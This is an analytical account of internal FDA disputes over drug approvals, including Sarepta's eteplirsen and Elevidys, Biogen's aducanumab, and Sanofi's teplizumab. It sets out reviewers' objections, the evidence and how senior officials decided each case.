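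Borio added that, in her own opinion, the data did not support approval. She worried that approving the drug at this dose would encourage other sponsors to apply before doing enough research and discourage companies from developing better treatments.

### The question Califf answered

Califf received the board's report in August and decided on September 16 to defer to Woodcock's "judgment and authority". Lincoln Daily News reports that he found no basis for thinking patients or other outsiders had unduly influenced her. But he warned that the serious shortcomings of Sarepta's program should not set a broad precedent for rare diseases. According to BioPharma Dive, he considered Woodcock's unusual involvement consistent with her well-known hands-on style.

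In November, Califf explained that the decision "ended up being procedural" because he did not think a political appointee should rule on individual products (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016). He therefore decided whether he had grounds to take the decision away from the career official responsible for it, whereas Unger had asked whether the increase in dystrophin was reasonably likely to help patients.

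Califf's restraint kept a political appointee out of the decision, but the board had offered him another way to do that. He could have asked a panel of experts to assess the evidence and followed its advice. Waiting for the panel would have harmed the boys if eteplirsen worked. Because Califf didn't convene one, Unger went through the FDA's highest appeal and never received an independent scientific answer.

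Two days before the decision, he wrote to Califf that the record should show "there was no scientific basis" for Woodcock's conclusion. BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta's DMD Drug* reports that he described the approval as simply her judgment call. His criticism was too harsh, since she had cited evidence, though it was thin and indirect.

### What publication made possible

The FDA approved eteplirsen on September 19, 2016, and published records of the dispute with the approval. Reviewers had already expressed their doubts about the drug publicly at the April meeting. But the committee had voted before the second trial's dystrophin results arrived, and patients could not read the appeal until the FDA had decided. If the agency had refused the drug, it would not have had to publish the records.

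Woodcock's memorandum lists each boy's results, so readers can check her claim about dystrophin and the North Star scale. For the nine boys she used, the correlation is about 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. One boy strongly influences that figure. He had the most dystrophin and lost only three points, but he started with a very low score and so had few points to lose. Without him, the correlation falls to about 0.62. That still favors her claim, as does his walking distance, which barely declined, but a relationship among eight or nine boys could easily be due to chance.

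The file also helped correct the scientific literature. Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* reports that Califf, in his decision, called for the 2013 paper to be retracted. He and Unger later wrote to the journal together. BioSpace's *Sarepta’s Exondys 51 Saga Continues as More Details About FDA’s Criticism Uncovered* reports that the editor agreed to a correction in November 2016. By then the drug was on sale for about $300,000 a year.

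Documents released later showed that the opposition extended beyond Unger's office. Jenkins had strongly attacked Woodcock's handling of the case in a memo to Califf. Citeline's *Woodcock's 'Bias' In Sarepta Case Made Jenkins Worry About Future Drug Reviews* reports that he worried about leaving his office under her control when he retired. Ronald Farkas, who had led the review across disciplines, left the FDA before the approval. Unger stayed and continued to criticize the decision in public. When asked whether the approval would set a precedent, he replied "We hope not", according to Citeline's *FDA’s Unger On Exondys Approval As Precedent*.

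### The later evidence on exon skipping

The next dispute was over Sarepta's golodirsen (Vyondys 53), which works like eteplirsen but skips exon 53. The company again relied on a small increase in dystrophin. The FDA declined to approve the drug in 2019, when Unger objected to the surrogate endpoint and to the risks of infection and kidney damage. Sarepta appealed, and Peter Stein, who had succeeded Jenkins, granted the appeal that December. Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* reports that Stein also criticized the company for not running eteplirsen's confirmatory trial on time. In 2021 the agency approved a third drug of this kind, casimersen (Amondys 45).

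In November 2025 Sarepta announced that a placebo-controlled trial of golodirsen and casimersen had missed its main goal. After 96 weeks, the treated boys did not climb four steps significantly faster than those on placebo. The company blamed disruption during the COVID-19 pandemic and said it would still ask the FDA for full approval, based on all the evidence. Woodcock had written in 2016 that a planned randomized trial of a related drug could show how well dystrophin predicted a benefit, and by that test the result counts against her.

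It does not prove eteplirsen is useless, because the drugs act on different mutations and a trial can miss a small effect. Studies funded by Sarepta have suggested that boys on eteplirsen lose walking ability and lung function more slowly than untreated boys from other studies, but such comparisons have the weakness that worried reviewers in 2016. Eteplirsen's own confirmatory trial, which compares the approved dose with higher ones, had not reported a result when Sarepta made its announcement. Nine years after the approval, eteplirsen was still on sale, and the reviewers' claim that nobody had shown a benefit still held.

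### Elevidys and the biologics center

Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys led to a similar dispute in the FDA's biologics center, then headed by Peter Marks. A single infusion of a modified virus gives muscle cells a gene for an engineered, much shorter form of dystrophin. In June 2023 Marks granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could walk, although his reviewers had recommended refusal. They doubted that the amount of this artificial protein predicted a benefit. In an earlier trial, the treated boys as a whole had not done significantly better than those given a placebo, but Marks gave weight to more favorable results in the youngest.

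That October, a larger trial of 125 boys also missed its main goal. After a year, those on Elevidys had gained 0.65 points more on the North Star scale than those on placebo, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. Some secondary measures, such as the time taken to stand up, looked better. In June 2024 Marks overruled his reviewers and two senior officials, granting the therapy full approval for patients aged four and over who could walk and accelerated approval for those who could not.

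In 2025 Sarepta reported that two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after receiving Elevidys. A third patient died in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. By then, Marks had been forced out of the agency for unrelated reasons. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company at first refused, then agreed. A week later the agency let it resume treatment of patients who could walk. In November the FDA added a boxed warning about liver failure and removed the approval for patients who could not walk.

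The reviewers' main objection concerned the therapy's benefit, and the deaths do not show that they were right about it. The label had warned of serious liver injury since 2023, so Marks knew of that danger when he approved the therapy. But whether a fatal risk is acceptable depends on how much the treatment helps. For boys who could no longer walk, the evidence of benefit came mainly from the level of the engineered protein, so the FDA had little evidence of benefit to weigh against the deaths when it reconsidered treating them.

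## Aducanumab, 2021: statisticians against approval

Nobody at the FDA disputed that aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, removes amyloid beta, the protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. The staff disagreed about whether it slowed patients' decline, because two trials of the same design had produced opposite results.

### Two trials and an early stop

Billy Dunn, who headed the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, described the trials in his memorandum explaining the approval (Dunn 2021). Studies 301 and 302 enrolled people aged 50 to 85 who had amyloid on a brain scan and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Each patient was randomly assigned to a low dose, a high dose or a placebo, infused every four weeks for about 18 months. The main outcome was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of thinking and daily functioning on which higher scores are worse.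 Biogen planned for 450 patients in each group, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a point.

Carriers of the gene variant ApoE ε4 are more prone to brain swelling on the drug, so Biogen at first gave carriers in the high-dose group no more than 6 mg per kilogram, while other patients in that group received 10 mg. Partway through the trials, it raised the carriers' dose to 10 mg as well. Study 301 was further along by then, so fewer of its carriers received the full dose for long.

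Halfway through the trials, an independent committee checked whether they were worth continuing. It calculated each trial's chance of success by assuming that future patients would benefit by the average amount seen so far in the two trials combined. The chance was below 20 percent for both doses in both trials, and Biogen stopped the trials on March 21, 2019. But the calculation used data only up to December 2018, though the trials had kept collecting results. The two trials' results had also begun to diverge by then, so averaging them made Study 302 look less promising than it was. Biogen later analyzed all the data according to the original plan and found that Study 302 had succeeded.

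| | Study 302 | Study 301 |
|---|---|---|
| High dose against placebo, main outcome | 0.39 points less decline (22%), p = 0.012 | Slightly more decline, p = 0.83 |
| Low dose against placebo, main outcome | Small benefit, not significant | Similar small benefit, not significant |
| High dose, three secondary outcomes | All significantly better | Two slightly better, not significant |
| Amyloid plaque | Clearly reduced | Clearly reduced |

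The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the drug does nothing. The two results are hard to reconcile. By a rough calculation that assumes both trials were equally precise, the better of two trials of a useless drug would look as good as Study 302 about 12 times in 1,000. If the drug truly slowed decline by 0.39 points, the worse of two trials would look as bad as Study 301 about 6 times in 1,000. A smaller benefit fits both trials better. The average of the two results is about 0.18 points, with a 95 percent interval from roughly no effect to 0.4, and it is doubtful that patients would notice so small a difference.

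### Massie's case against approval

Tristan Massie, the statistical reviewer, recommended refusal, and three more senior statisticians concurred. He argued that the planned comparison of randomly assigned groups was the only valid analysis of Study 301. Reviewers could look for reasons the trial had failed, but anything they found would be weaker evidence, because anyone who searches a failed trial for patients who did well is likely to find some.

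Massie also tested the proposed explanations for Study 301's failure. *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of documents published by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, includes minutes of two meetings at which the statisticians presented their results. If Study 301 had failed because patients received too little of the drug, higher doses should have worked better elsewhere. Among patients who joined after the dosing change, the low dose did better than the high dose in Study 302, and the two doses did about equally well in Study 301. Patients without the gene variant had been assigned to the full dose from the start, but they generally responded less than carriers in both trials.

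The clinical team had also pointed to four patients in Study 301's high-dose group who declined unusually fast. Massie found that removing three of them did not change the result, but other analyses in the file showed that such patients could affect it, depending on the cutoff used to define them.

Massie offered another explanation for the results of Study 302. Its placebo patients had declined faster after the dosing change than those in Study 301, which would make the drug look better even if it did nothing. Fierce Biotech's *New FDA papers reveal internal split over Biogen's Aduhelm approval* quotes him as saying that the results could be "explained by a randomly worsened placebo after the dose increase amendment". This was one of his weaker points. Peter Stein, the head of the Office of New Drugs, replied that the drug's advantage over placebo was about the same before and after the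 change. Massie was also relying on the kind of exploratory comparison he had criticized, though he used it to raise a doubt rather than prove a benefit.

The secondary outcomes in Study 302 looked impressive, but the plan was to test them in a fixed order. The low dose had failed on the main outcome, so Massie thought formal testing should have stopped there. Continuing could raise the chance of at least one false positive from 5 to 9.75 percent.

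His last objection was about the link between amyloid plaque loss and slower decline. Within Study 302, patients who lost more plaque did not clearly decline less. Across the trials, the relationship depended heavily on Study 103, a small early trial designed mainly to test safety. That trial had enrolled its dose groups one after another and pooled their placebo patients, so some placebo patients in the comparison had not been randomized against the high dose.

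### The clinical team's reply

Kevin Krudys, the clinical reviewer, recommended standard approval. He considered Study 302 "robust and exceptionally persuasive" because the drug had helped on several scales that measure different abilities and are only modestly correlated. He answered Massie's point about the testing order by noting that the plan had allowed a looser error limit for secondary outcomes.

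Krudys agreed that Study 301 was negative but thought it did not undermine Study 302, because the low dose had performed similarly in both trials. Study 301 patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses also did about as well as similar patients in Study 302 when the reviewers matched them with comparable placebo patients.

That finding is suggestive, but matching is a poor substitute for random assignment. Doctors suspended treatment in some patients with brain swelling, so those who kept receiving full doses may have differed from the rest in ways the matching missed. The dosing theory also does not explain why patients with an intermediate number of full doses had different results in the two trials.

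The clinical pharmacology team also favored approval. Its simulations suggested that the combined results were "practically impossible" if the drug did nothing. The statisticians objected that the team had redefined a false positive after seeing the data and left out some results that should have counted as false positives. On the main outcome alone, the chance of a false positive is roughly 12 in 1,000, which is unlikely but far from impossible.

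The pharmacologists had a better answer on amyloid. Patients decline at different rates for many reasons, which can hide a link between plaque removal and function that is visible when groups are compared. The pharmacologists compared seven antibodies that target amyloid and found that those that removed more plaque tended to preserve more function. This evidence did not depend on discounting the results of Study 301, and it became more important in the spring.

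### A year of work with the sponsor

Two months after the trials stopped, Dunn discussed the data with Biogen's head of research at a conference in Philadelphia. In June 2019, the FDA and the company agreed to analyze the data together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval*, a 2022 staff report for the House committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce, counts at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between them over the following year. At least 66 calls and exchanges had no official record. Biogen kept the minutes of many of the working meetings and emailed them to the agency.

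The FDA had good reason to cooperate with Biogen because Alzheimer's patients had few treatments and the company knew the data better than anyone. At the outset, the FDA listed five possible conclusions, including that the drug did not work.

Massie belonged to the small group that led the joint work. According to the FDA's internal review, which the House committees published in part, he told colleagues in the Office of Biostatistics in September 2019 that the evidence did not meet the standard for approval. The neurology reviewers were not at that meeting. In October, the FDA told Biogen that the evidence pointed to full approval, and the company announced the next day that it would apply. The internal review found no evidence that the neurologists and statisticians had discussed their disagreement.

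Around the same time, the joint work turned to explaining Study 301. Massie said the neurology division told the statisticians they were no longer needed, and it stopped inviting them to the working meetings. According to the statisticians, after Biogen applied in July 2020, Dunn told them they should concentrate on Study 302 and did not have to review Study 301. He and his staff regarded the rest as a question for clinicians and pharmacologists. The statisticians reviewed both trials anyway, including Study 301, which mattered most to the dispute.

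This arrangement could put pressure on a dissenter even if everyone acted in good faith. The clinical reviewers had spent months with Biogen looking for reasons to discount a negative trial, and the FDA had told the company that approval was likely. A statistician who then rejected the analysis was also challenging a year of his colleagues' work.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) proposed a firewall that would bar staff who had worked this closely with a sponsor from reviewing the resulting application. This would keep their attachment to earlier work from influencing the review, but it would also remove the people who knew the data best. In this case it would have disqualified Massie as well as Krudys. The FDA could have addressed the problem without losing that expertise by including the statisticians throughout and recording their objections before telling Biogen what it thought.

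### Appendix 2

Dunn's office and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee meeting on November 6, 2020, although the FDA and the sponsor normally write separate ones. The agency's cancer office had used joint documents nine times to avoid repetition, but its staff told the internal reviewers that the format was a poor choice when FDA disciplines disagreed.

Biogen saw drafts of the FDA's responses to the company's arguments. In October, the FDA asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section, and the House committees found it there in the final version. The statisticians received the document two or three days before their comments were due. Dunn said he had not grasped how far they disagreed until about ten days before the deadline, when Massie submitted a separate review. The statisticians replied that they had raised the same issues in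 earlier meetings with Biogen.

Massie's review appeared in full, but as "Appendix 2", starting on page 246 of a document of more than 300 pages. The main text was more favorable to the drug. In slides it later used to defend its application, Biogen claimed that "Biogen and the FDA" had concluded that Study 301 did not meaningfully detract from the case for the drug. Dunn's office held that view, but the FDA's statisticians had rejected it in writing.

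At the advisory committee meeting, Dunn opened the FDA's presentations with a strong case for approval. Massie said in a recorded talk that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" of a benefit and called for another study, RAPS reported. Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing* reports that the members praised the statistical review and complained that the briefing document was biased toward the drug. They also objected to voting questions that asked them to consider Study 302 separately from Study 301. None of the 11 members voted that Study 302 could serve as the main evidence for approval.

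In one respect this was a success for the FDA, because Massie, unlike Mosholder in February 2004, presented his objections in public before the agency decided. But the internal review found that the statisticians and neurologists had left it too late to follow the Equal Voice policy's recommendation and take their dispute to more senior officials before the meeting. Stein learned of the dispute only around the time the documents were due. The FDA had promised a decision by December, and both sides thought postponing the meeting would make this very difficult.

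### The switch to accelerated approval

The drug center's Medical Policy and Program Review Council, a group of senior officials that advises on difficult decisions, heard both sides on March 31 and April 7, 2021. Its members agreed that Study 302 was positive and Study 301 negative. Most thought the evidence fell short of the standard for approval and recommended a third trial. One member argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly refusing it, since millions of people might take it without benefit and some would be harmed.

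Near the end, a senior official suggested accelerated approval, but the council did not discuss it. On April 26, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the center director, held a meeting to consider it. Stein and Dunn recommended it. Marks, from the biologics center, and Richard Pazdur, who headed the FDA's cancer program, supported it, as did Cavazzoni. Sylva Collins, head of the Office of Biostatistics, opposed it, saying there was too little evidence for any kind of approval. Her superior, ShaAvhree Buckman-Garner, said she understood both sides, according to Fierce Biotech. Two days later the FDA told Biogen of the new plan, and on June 7 it approved the drug.

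The statisticians concluded that Biogen had not shown that aducanumab slowed patients' decline, as standard approval required, and Stein effectively agreed. In his memorandum, quoted by the trade publication MM+M, he wrote that the evidence was "short of what we would require for standard approval". Accelerated approval depended on whether the drug reduced amyloid, which everybody accepted, and whether this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Massie's argument about two conflicting trials, the strongest part of his review, was therefore no longer decisive. His doubts about amyloid still applied, but he had raised them as part of a different argument.

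The FDA did not ask its outside advisers whether lowering amyloid could justify approval. Dunn had told the advisory committee that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", and the agency did not consult the committee again. FDA guidance from 2018 still stated that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on such markers would predict a benefit. The FDA told the House committees that it had relied on trials of aducanumab and two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of the data had not been available when the advisers met in November.

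Dunn cited those other drugs, the central role of amyloid in the disease, and the clinical results of Study 302, which officials had just found insufficient for standard approval. Officials could legitimately use those results again, because "reasonably likely" is a lower standard. But then Study 301 has to count too, and in that trial the high dose removed amyloid without slowing decline. Dunn acknowledged that this high-dose group was the exception to the pattern he relied on.

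Accelerated approval normally lets patients get a drug without waiting for clinical results that may take years, but Biogen already had clinical results, and they conflicted. Stein conceded that the case was unusual but argued that patients could lose brain function irreversibly while they waited for another trial. Cavazzoni wrote that she disagreed with the biostatistics office's recommendation. The FDA posted the memoranda on June 22, as the law requires after an approval, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA’s decision to approve Biogen’s Aduhelm* (2021). The public knew of Massie's objections seven months before the approval but learned of Collins's only after it. By June 22, three members of the advisory committee had resigned in protest.

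### Brain swelling and bleeding

The uncertainty about benefit mattered more because the drug often caused changes visible on brain scans. Among 1,105 patients assigned to 10 mg per kilogram, 41 percent had swelling, small bleeds or iron deposits left by bleeding, compared with 10 percent on placebo. Swelling affected 35 percent, compared with 3 percent on placebo. It occurred in 42 percent of carriers of the gene variant and 20 percent of other patients. Both swelling and either bleeding or iron deposits occurred in 21 percent, compared with 1 percent on placebo.

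About a quarter of the high-dose patients with any of these changes, or roughly one in ten of all high-dose patients, had symptoms, most often headache or confusion. Serious symptoms occurred in 0.3 percent, and larger bleeds were no more common than on placebo. Dunn reported that the swelling eventually resolved in 98 percent of cases and concluded that warnings and regular scans would make the risk acceptable.

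The swelling also made the evidence of benefit harder to interpret, because patients or doctors who knew about it could guess who was receiving the drug. The trials were designed to keep this information from the staff who scored the patients. Krudys's team found similar benefits in Study 302 patients with and without swelling, which is somewhat reassuring.

The first label allowed treatment of anyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people in its early stages. A month later, after criticism from doctors, the FDA added that treatment should begin in patients like those in the trials.

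### The investigations and the end of sales

After complaints from Public Citizen, the drug center reviewed its own conduct in early 2021. The center's Office of Medical Policy interviewed six officials and finished on May 30, eight days before the approval. It concluded that the contacts with Biogen before the application had been appropriate, though more extensive than usual. It also found that the dispute had surfaced too late and that the joint briefing document had been a mistake. It recommended using such documents only when the FDA's disciplines agree, briefing senior officials earlier, and keeping records of informal contacts with sponsors.

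In July 2021, Stein proposed a workshop on scientific disagreement, training in record-keeping and new guidelines for advisory committee meetings. The FDA was still carrying out the recommendations in August 2022. That December, the House committees published their findings after an 18-month investigation and called the approval process "rife with irregularities". They recommended that the agency record all substantive contacts with sponsors, adopt a protocol for joint briefing documents and update its guidance on Alzheimer's drugs.

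They also rejected the internal review's defense of the collaboration. Dunn had thought that Study 302 might be "a home run", and the internal reviewers accepted this as a reason to work so closely with Biogen. But the FDA had agreed to the joint work before anyone had done the analyses needed to judge the trial. That criticism is a little unfair, since the joint work was meant to produce those analyses. The missing records are harder to excuse, because without them nobody can establish how much Biogen influenced the agency's thinking.

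Few patients took the drug outside trials. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price, but several hospitals and insurers refused to use or cover it. Sales in 2021 came to $3 million. In April 2022, Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in approved studies, and Biogen dismantled most of its sales operation. In January 2024, the company announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit. Biogen said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness.

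Without that trial, the conflict between Study 301 and Study 302 remains unresolved. In September 2022, Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab had slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 patients. Another amyloid antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two trials that November. The lecanemab result supports Dunn's view that removing amyloid can help patients, but it does not show that aducanumab helped them. Massie had asked for another trial to determine whether it did.

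## Teplizumab, 2026: a center director's safety objection against her reviewers

In most of the earlier disputes, reviewers urged caution and their managers favored the drug. With teplizumab (Tzield), an infusion for type 1 diabetes, the review team unanimously recommended approving a new use, and the acting head of the drug center, Tracy Beth Høeg, blocked it because she thought the risks were too great. She could stop the approval without filing an appeal, and she left no written account of her reasons.

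In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin. Teplizumab is an antibody that acts on the immune cells responsible. The FDA first approved it in 2022 for people with stage 2 disease, whose blood sugar is already abnormal, to delay stage 3, when the body can't make enough insulin. The sponsor, Sanofi, then asked the FDA to approve it for adults and children aged eight and over who had recently reached stage 3.

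The main evidence was PROTECT, a placebo-controlled trial in children and adolescents. It measured C-peptide, which the pancreas releases along with insulin, so its level shows how much insulin a patient still makes. The reviewers found that teplizumab clearly slowed the loss of C-peptide. Because C-peptide is a surrogate endpoint, they proposed accelerated approval.

### The voucher and the council

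In June 2025 Commissioner Marty Makary launched the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which promised to cut review times from 10–12 months to one or two. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, explains that a drug had to serve one of five national priorities. Each voucher covered one product, and the company could not transfer it. A sponsor with a voucher could submit its application in parts and had more contact with the agency.

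The program also had a council that voted on applications. After the review team presented its findings and a preliminary recommendation, the members voted on questions such as whether the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Normally a division director, who is a career official, signs off on a new use of an approved drug. *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, a Reuters article by Wingrove and Abutaleb, describes the council as a body of political appointees that included Høeg and Vinay Prasad, the head of the biologics center.

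Critics mostly feared that the council would favor companies that had pleased the president, for example by cutting prices, and would rush their drugs through review. At a public hearing in June 2026, former FDA official Peter Lurie said the program gave review decisions to political appointees and endangered patients by shortening reviews. With teplizumab, however, the appointee wanted to stop the drug, and the review took nearly 11 months.

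Michael Davis, who succeeded Høeg, recorded in his FDA memorandum of June 12, 2026, that neither Sanofi nor the review division had asked for a voucher. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg’s role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) points out that this contradicts Makary's claim that the agency chose drugs from nominations by review staff.

### Three votes and a missed deadline

The FDA received the application in July 2025 and at first aimed to decide by January 21, 2026. It moved the date to April 21 after Sanofi submitted a major amendment in November. BioSpace, citing Reuters, attributes the delay to reports of two seizures, a blood clot and a death. Both explanations could be right if the amendment dealt with those reports, but the FDA's approval letter mentions only the amendment.

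The council first voted on October 28, four days after the FDA notified Sanofi of the voucher. The first statistical review was eight days old, and the reviewers did not finish the clinical review until almost five months later. On February 2, a few members of the review team briefed Makary, Høeg and Prasad without a vote. The council voted again on April 1 and April 8.

According to the FDA memorandum, Høeg objected at all three council meetings, including the one in October, before she ran the drug center. Davis does not give the result of any vote, so it is impossible to tell whether the council supported her or also disagreed with her.

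At a meeting on April 9, Høeg told the review team and the head of the Office of New Drugs that she could not approve the application. She had asked the drug safety office to examine the cancer risk, but its report is dated April 14. She appears to have announced her position before the report was final, though she may have seen a draft. Janet Woodcock similarly told the eteplirsen reviewers her decision before seeing their draft reviews.

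On April 21, the FDA told Sanofi that the agency would miss the deadline because it wanted to hold a public advisory committee meeting. The dispute reached the press in May. According to BioSpace, unnamed sources told STAT, a health news outlet, that Høeg had asked for the meeting once it became clear she would have to override her staff. They also said that Sanofi had asked the FDA to take teplizumab out of the voucher program. Davis's memorandum later confirmed the disagreement and the plan for a meeting, but it does not mention a request from Sanofi. The company declined to discuss its talks with the FDA.

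The day before that report, Makary told CNBC that every decision to accept or reject a product during his tenure had followed the primary review team's recommendation. The teplizumab reviewers had recommended approval, and the deadline had passed without one. This did not strictly contradict Makary, because the FDA had not rejected the drug either.

Makary resigned soon afterwards, and Høeg lost her job on May 15. Davis read the reviews, met the review team and signed his memorandum shortly after 1 p.m. on June 12. He supported approval but left the diabetes division to sign the approval letter, which an official there did about two and a half hours later.

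### Ketoacidosis, Epstein-Barr virus and cancer

The main dangers Høeg raised were diabetic ketoacidosis, Epstein-Barr virus and cancer. In ketoacidosis, a patient without enough insulin breaks down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood, sometimes fatally. Most people carry Epstein-Barr virus for life without symptoms, but a drug that weakens the immune system can let it become active again. In rare cases that leads to uncontrolled growth of white blood cells, which links the virus to cancer.

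Davis summarized what the specialists had concluded about each of them:

| Question | Who examined it | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis and serious infections in PROTECT | Clinical and statistical reviewers | Unlikely to be related to teplizumab |
| Epstein-Barr virus | Antiviral specialists (two reports) and blood cancer specialists (one report) | Reactivation is biologically plausible, as with similar drugs; strengthen the warnings and add a boxed warning |
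| Cancer | Drug safety office, at Høeg's request | Five cases of tumors and the published research do not implicate teplizumab as a direct cause; change the label and keep monitoring |
| Serious side effects reported in US patients under 18 | Drug safety office | No new safety problem and no deaths directly associated with the drug |

The specialists shared Høeg's worry about Epstein-Barr virus but disagreed with her about whether warnings and blood tests would make the risk acceptable. The label in the FDA's *Approval Package for Application Number 761183Orig1s010* (2026) offers some support for the specialists. In PROTECT, 51 percent of patients on teplizumab developed a low count of lymphocytes, the white blood cells that control viruses, compared with 3 percent on placebo. Only 1.4 percent had a severe shortage lasting a week or more. Most of the serious viral cases were in patients who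 had kept taking the drug despite a severe and persistent shortage. A rule to stop treatment in such patients should prevent many of these cases, if doctors follow it.

The cancer question is harder to settle. Sanofi told BioSpace that more than 1,000 patients had received teplizumab over 30 years of development, that three had developed cancer, and that nobody had established a causal link. The drug safety office reviewed five cases, perhaps because it counted tumors more broadly. Three cancers in 1,000 patients would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.6 to 9 per 1,000, too wide a range to rule out a substantial increase. The drug safety office could not determine whether teplizumab had caused the cancers. Sanofi was already running a registry study of long-term safety and had to follow PROTECT participants for another 42 months.

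One could reasonably argue against approval. The proven benefit was a slower decline in C-peptide, a laboratory measure, and the patients were children who could live with diabetes on insulin. Some doctors would not accept even a small risk of life-threatening infection or cancer for that benefit. The review team, however, judged that C-peptide was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit and that the label could reduce the risks. Høeg may have had a better argument, but the file does not show what it was.

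### A narrower use and a stronger warning

Sanofi wanted approval to "delay the progression" of recently diagnosed stage 3 diabetes in adults and children from age eight. The FDA approved teplizumab only for patients aged 8 to 17, and only to delay the decline in their own insulin production. The narrower wording matches the evidence better, since PROTECT enrolled children and adolescents and measured C-peptide. It also leaves out adults, in whom a severe lymphocyte shortage may last longer.

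The label gained a boxed warning about Epstein-Barr virus and the related cytomegalovirus. Doctors must test for active infection before treatment and must not give the drug to anyone who has one or whose immune system is already weakened. During each 12-day course, they must check lymphocyte counts every two or three days. If a severe shortage lasts a week, the patient must stop taking the drug permanently. These rules also cover patients with stage 2 disease.

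According to the record, Høeg deserves little of the credit for these changes. The specialists on viruses and blood cancers recommended the boxed warning, and the review team itself had offered the council a narrower use. Her questions may have made the reviewers more careful, but nobody documented that.

The delay also made some children ineligible for treatment, which must start within eight weeks of a stage 3 diagnosis. Children diagnosed between about February 24 and April 17 would have been eligible if the FDA had approved the drug on April 21, but by June 12 they were too late. The confirmatory trial, which Sanofi must complete by June 2029, should show whether they missed an important benefit.

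An advisory committee would have taken longer still. In his FDA memorandum, Davis argued that such meetings take a lot of time and staff, and that none of the reviewers had written that one would help. He was probably right that outside experts would have added little to so many consistent reviews. But a public meeting would have required somebody to present the case against approval, and Høeg's objection would have been heard in public, as Tristan Massie's criticism of aducanumab was in 2020.

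### Høeg's account

Davis tried to take Høeg's concerns into account, but he noted that she had provided no written review of the safety findings, the proposed label changes or the consults. His memorandum therefore contains no opposing argument. Everything in the file about her position comes from the successor who reversed it. BioCentury concluded that the voucher process had let political appointees overrule career staff without documentation. FDA rules require a decision-maker to explain why she disagrees with her staff, and Høeg had at least a month to do so between the April 9 meeting and her dismissal.

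Høeg described her firing in an interview with the journalist Maryanne Demasi. According to Demasi's article, *FDA official Tracy Høeg fired after refusing to resign*, two officials told Høeg to resign or be terminated, and she refused. They said the order came from someone "way above their pay grade". Høeg suspected that the administration no longer wanted Makary's closest allies in the agency. She did not attribute her firing to teplizumab.

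Høeg also described constant pressure from industry, which often came through senior management in phone calls and text messages. She said she was proud that the drug center had "held our ground" when the evidence fell short. She didn't name teplizumab, but her description could fit it. She praised the quality of the career scientists' work, which makes it odder that she never answered their teplizumab reviews in writing.

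Her claim about pressure deserves some weight, because a sponsor with a delayed drug has good reason to complain to her superiors. BioSpace's *Interim CDER head Høeg is out days after Makary* reports that she was the fifth person to hold the post in about 16 months, so a threat to her job would have been credible. But pressure from Sanofi would not explain why the FDA's own specialists in diabetes, infections, cancer and drug safety also disagreed with her.

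### Ten child deaths and an invitation to resign

In November 2025, Prasad told the biologics center's staff in a memorandum that COVID-19 vaccines had killed at least 10 children. He invited those who disagreed with his approach to resign. The memorandum leaked, and former FDA commissioners and news organizations disputed the claim about the deaths.

Høeg, who had worked on vaccine safety with Prasad, later said the assessment had come from career staff. The DisInformation Chronicle's *Fired FDA Official Dr. Tracy Beth Høeg Exposes What’s Hidden*, a sympathetic account of an interview with her, says she learned of the staff's findings shortly after joining the FDA. It adds that Senator Ron Johnson released internal emails confirming that career staff wrote the assessment. If so, critics were wrong to accuse her or Prasad of inventing it.

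The emails would show who made the assessment but not whether vaccines caused the deaths. A death soon after vaccination can have another cause, and a reviewer needs medical records, and often an autopsy, to determine the cause. Even a reliable count of 10 deaths would not show whether vaccination was a bad choice for children, because that also depends on how many received the vaccine and how many deaths it prevented.

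Prasad may have seen himself as defending a safety finding that the agency had ignored, as David Graham said it had done with rofecoxib. But telling people who disagree to resign discourages objections that could have tested the finding. Employees who stayed after reading that memorandum had reason to doubt the FDA's promise to protect dissenters from retaliation.

### Moderna's flu vaccine

Three months later, in February 2026, the FDA refused to begin reviewing Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine. Prasad signed the letter, which said that the company had not provided an "adequate and well-controlled" trial. His subordinate David Kaslow, who headed the center's vaccines office, had reportedly put his disagreement with the decision in a memorandum. This account comes from press reports and is less secure than the teplizumab record, which includes a signed FDA document.

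Moderna published the refusal letter, and the following week the FDA reversed itself and agreed to review an amended application. BioSpace reports that the agency approved the vaccine in August, after Prasad had left. The approval suggests that the application deserved a review, as Kaslow had reportedly argued. It doesn't show that Prasad's criticism of the trial was baseless, because the application had been amended. Publishing the letter probably helped, since it let outsiders judge Prasad's reason within days.

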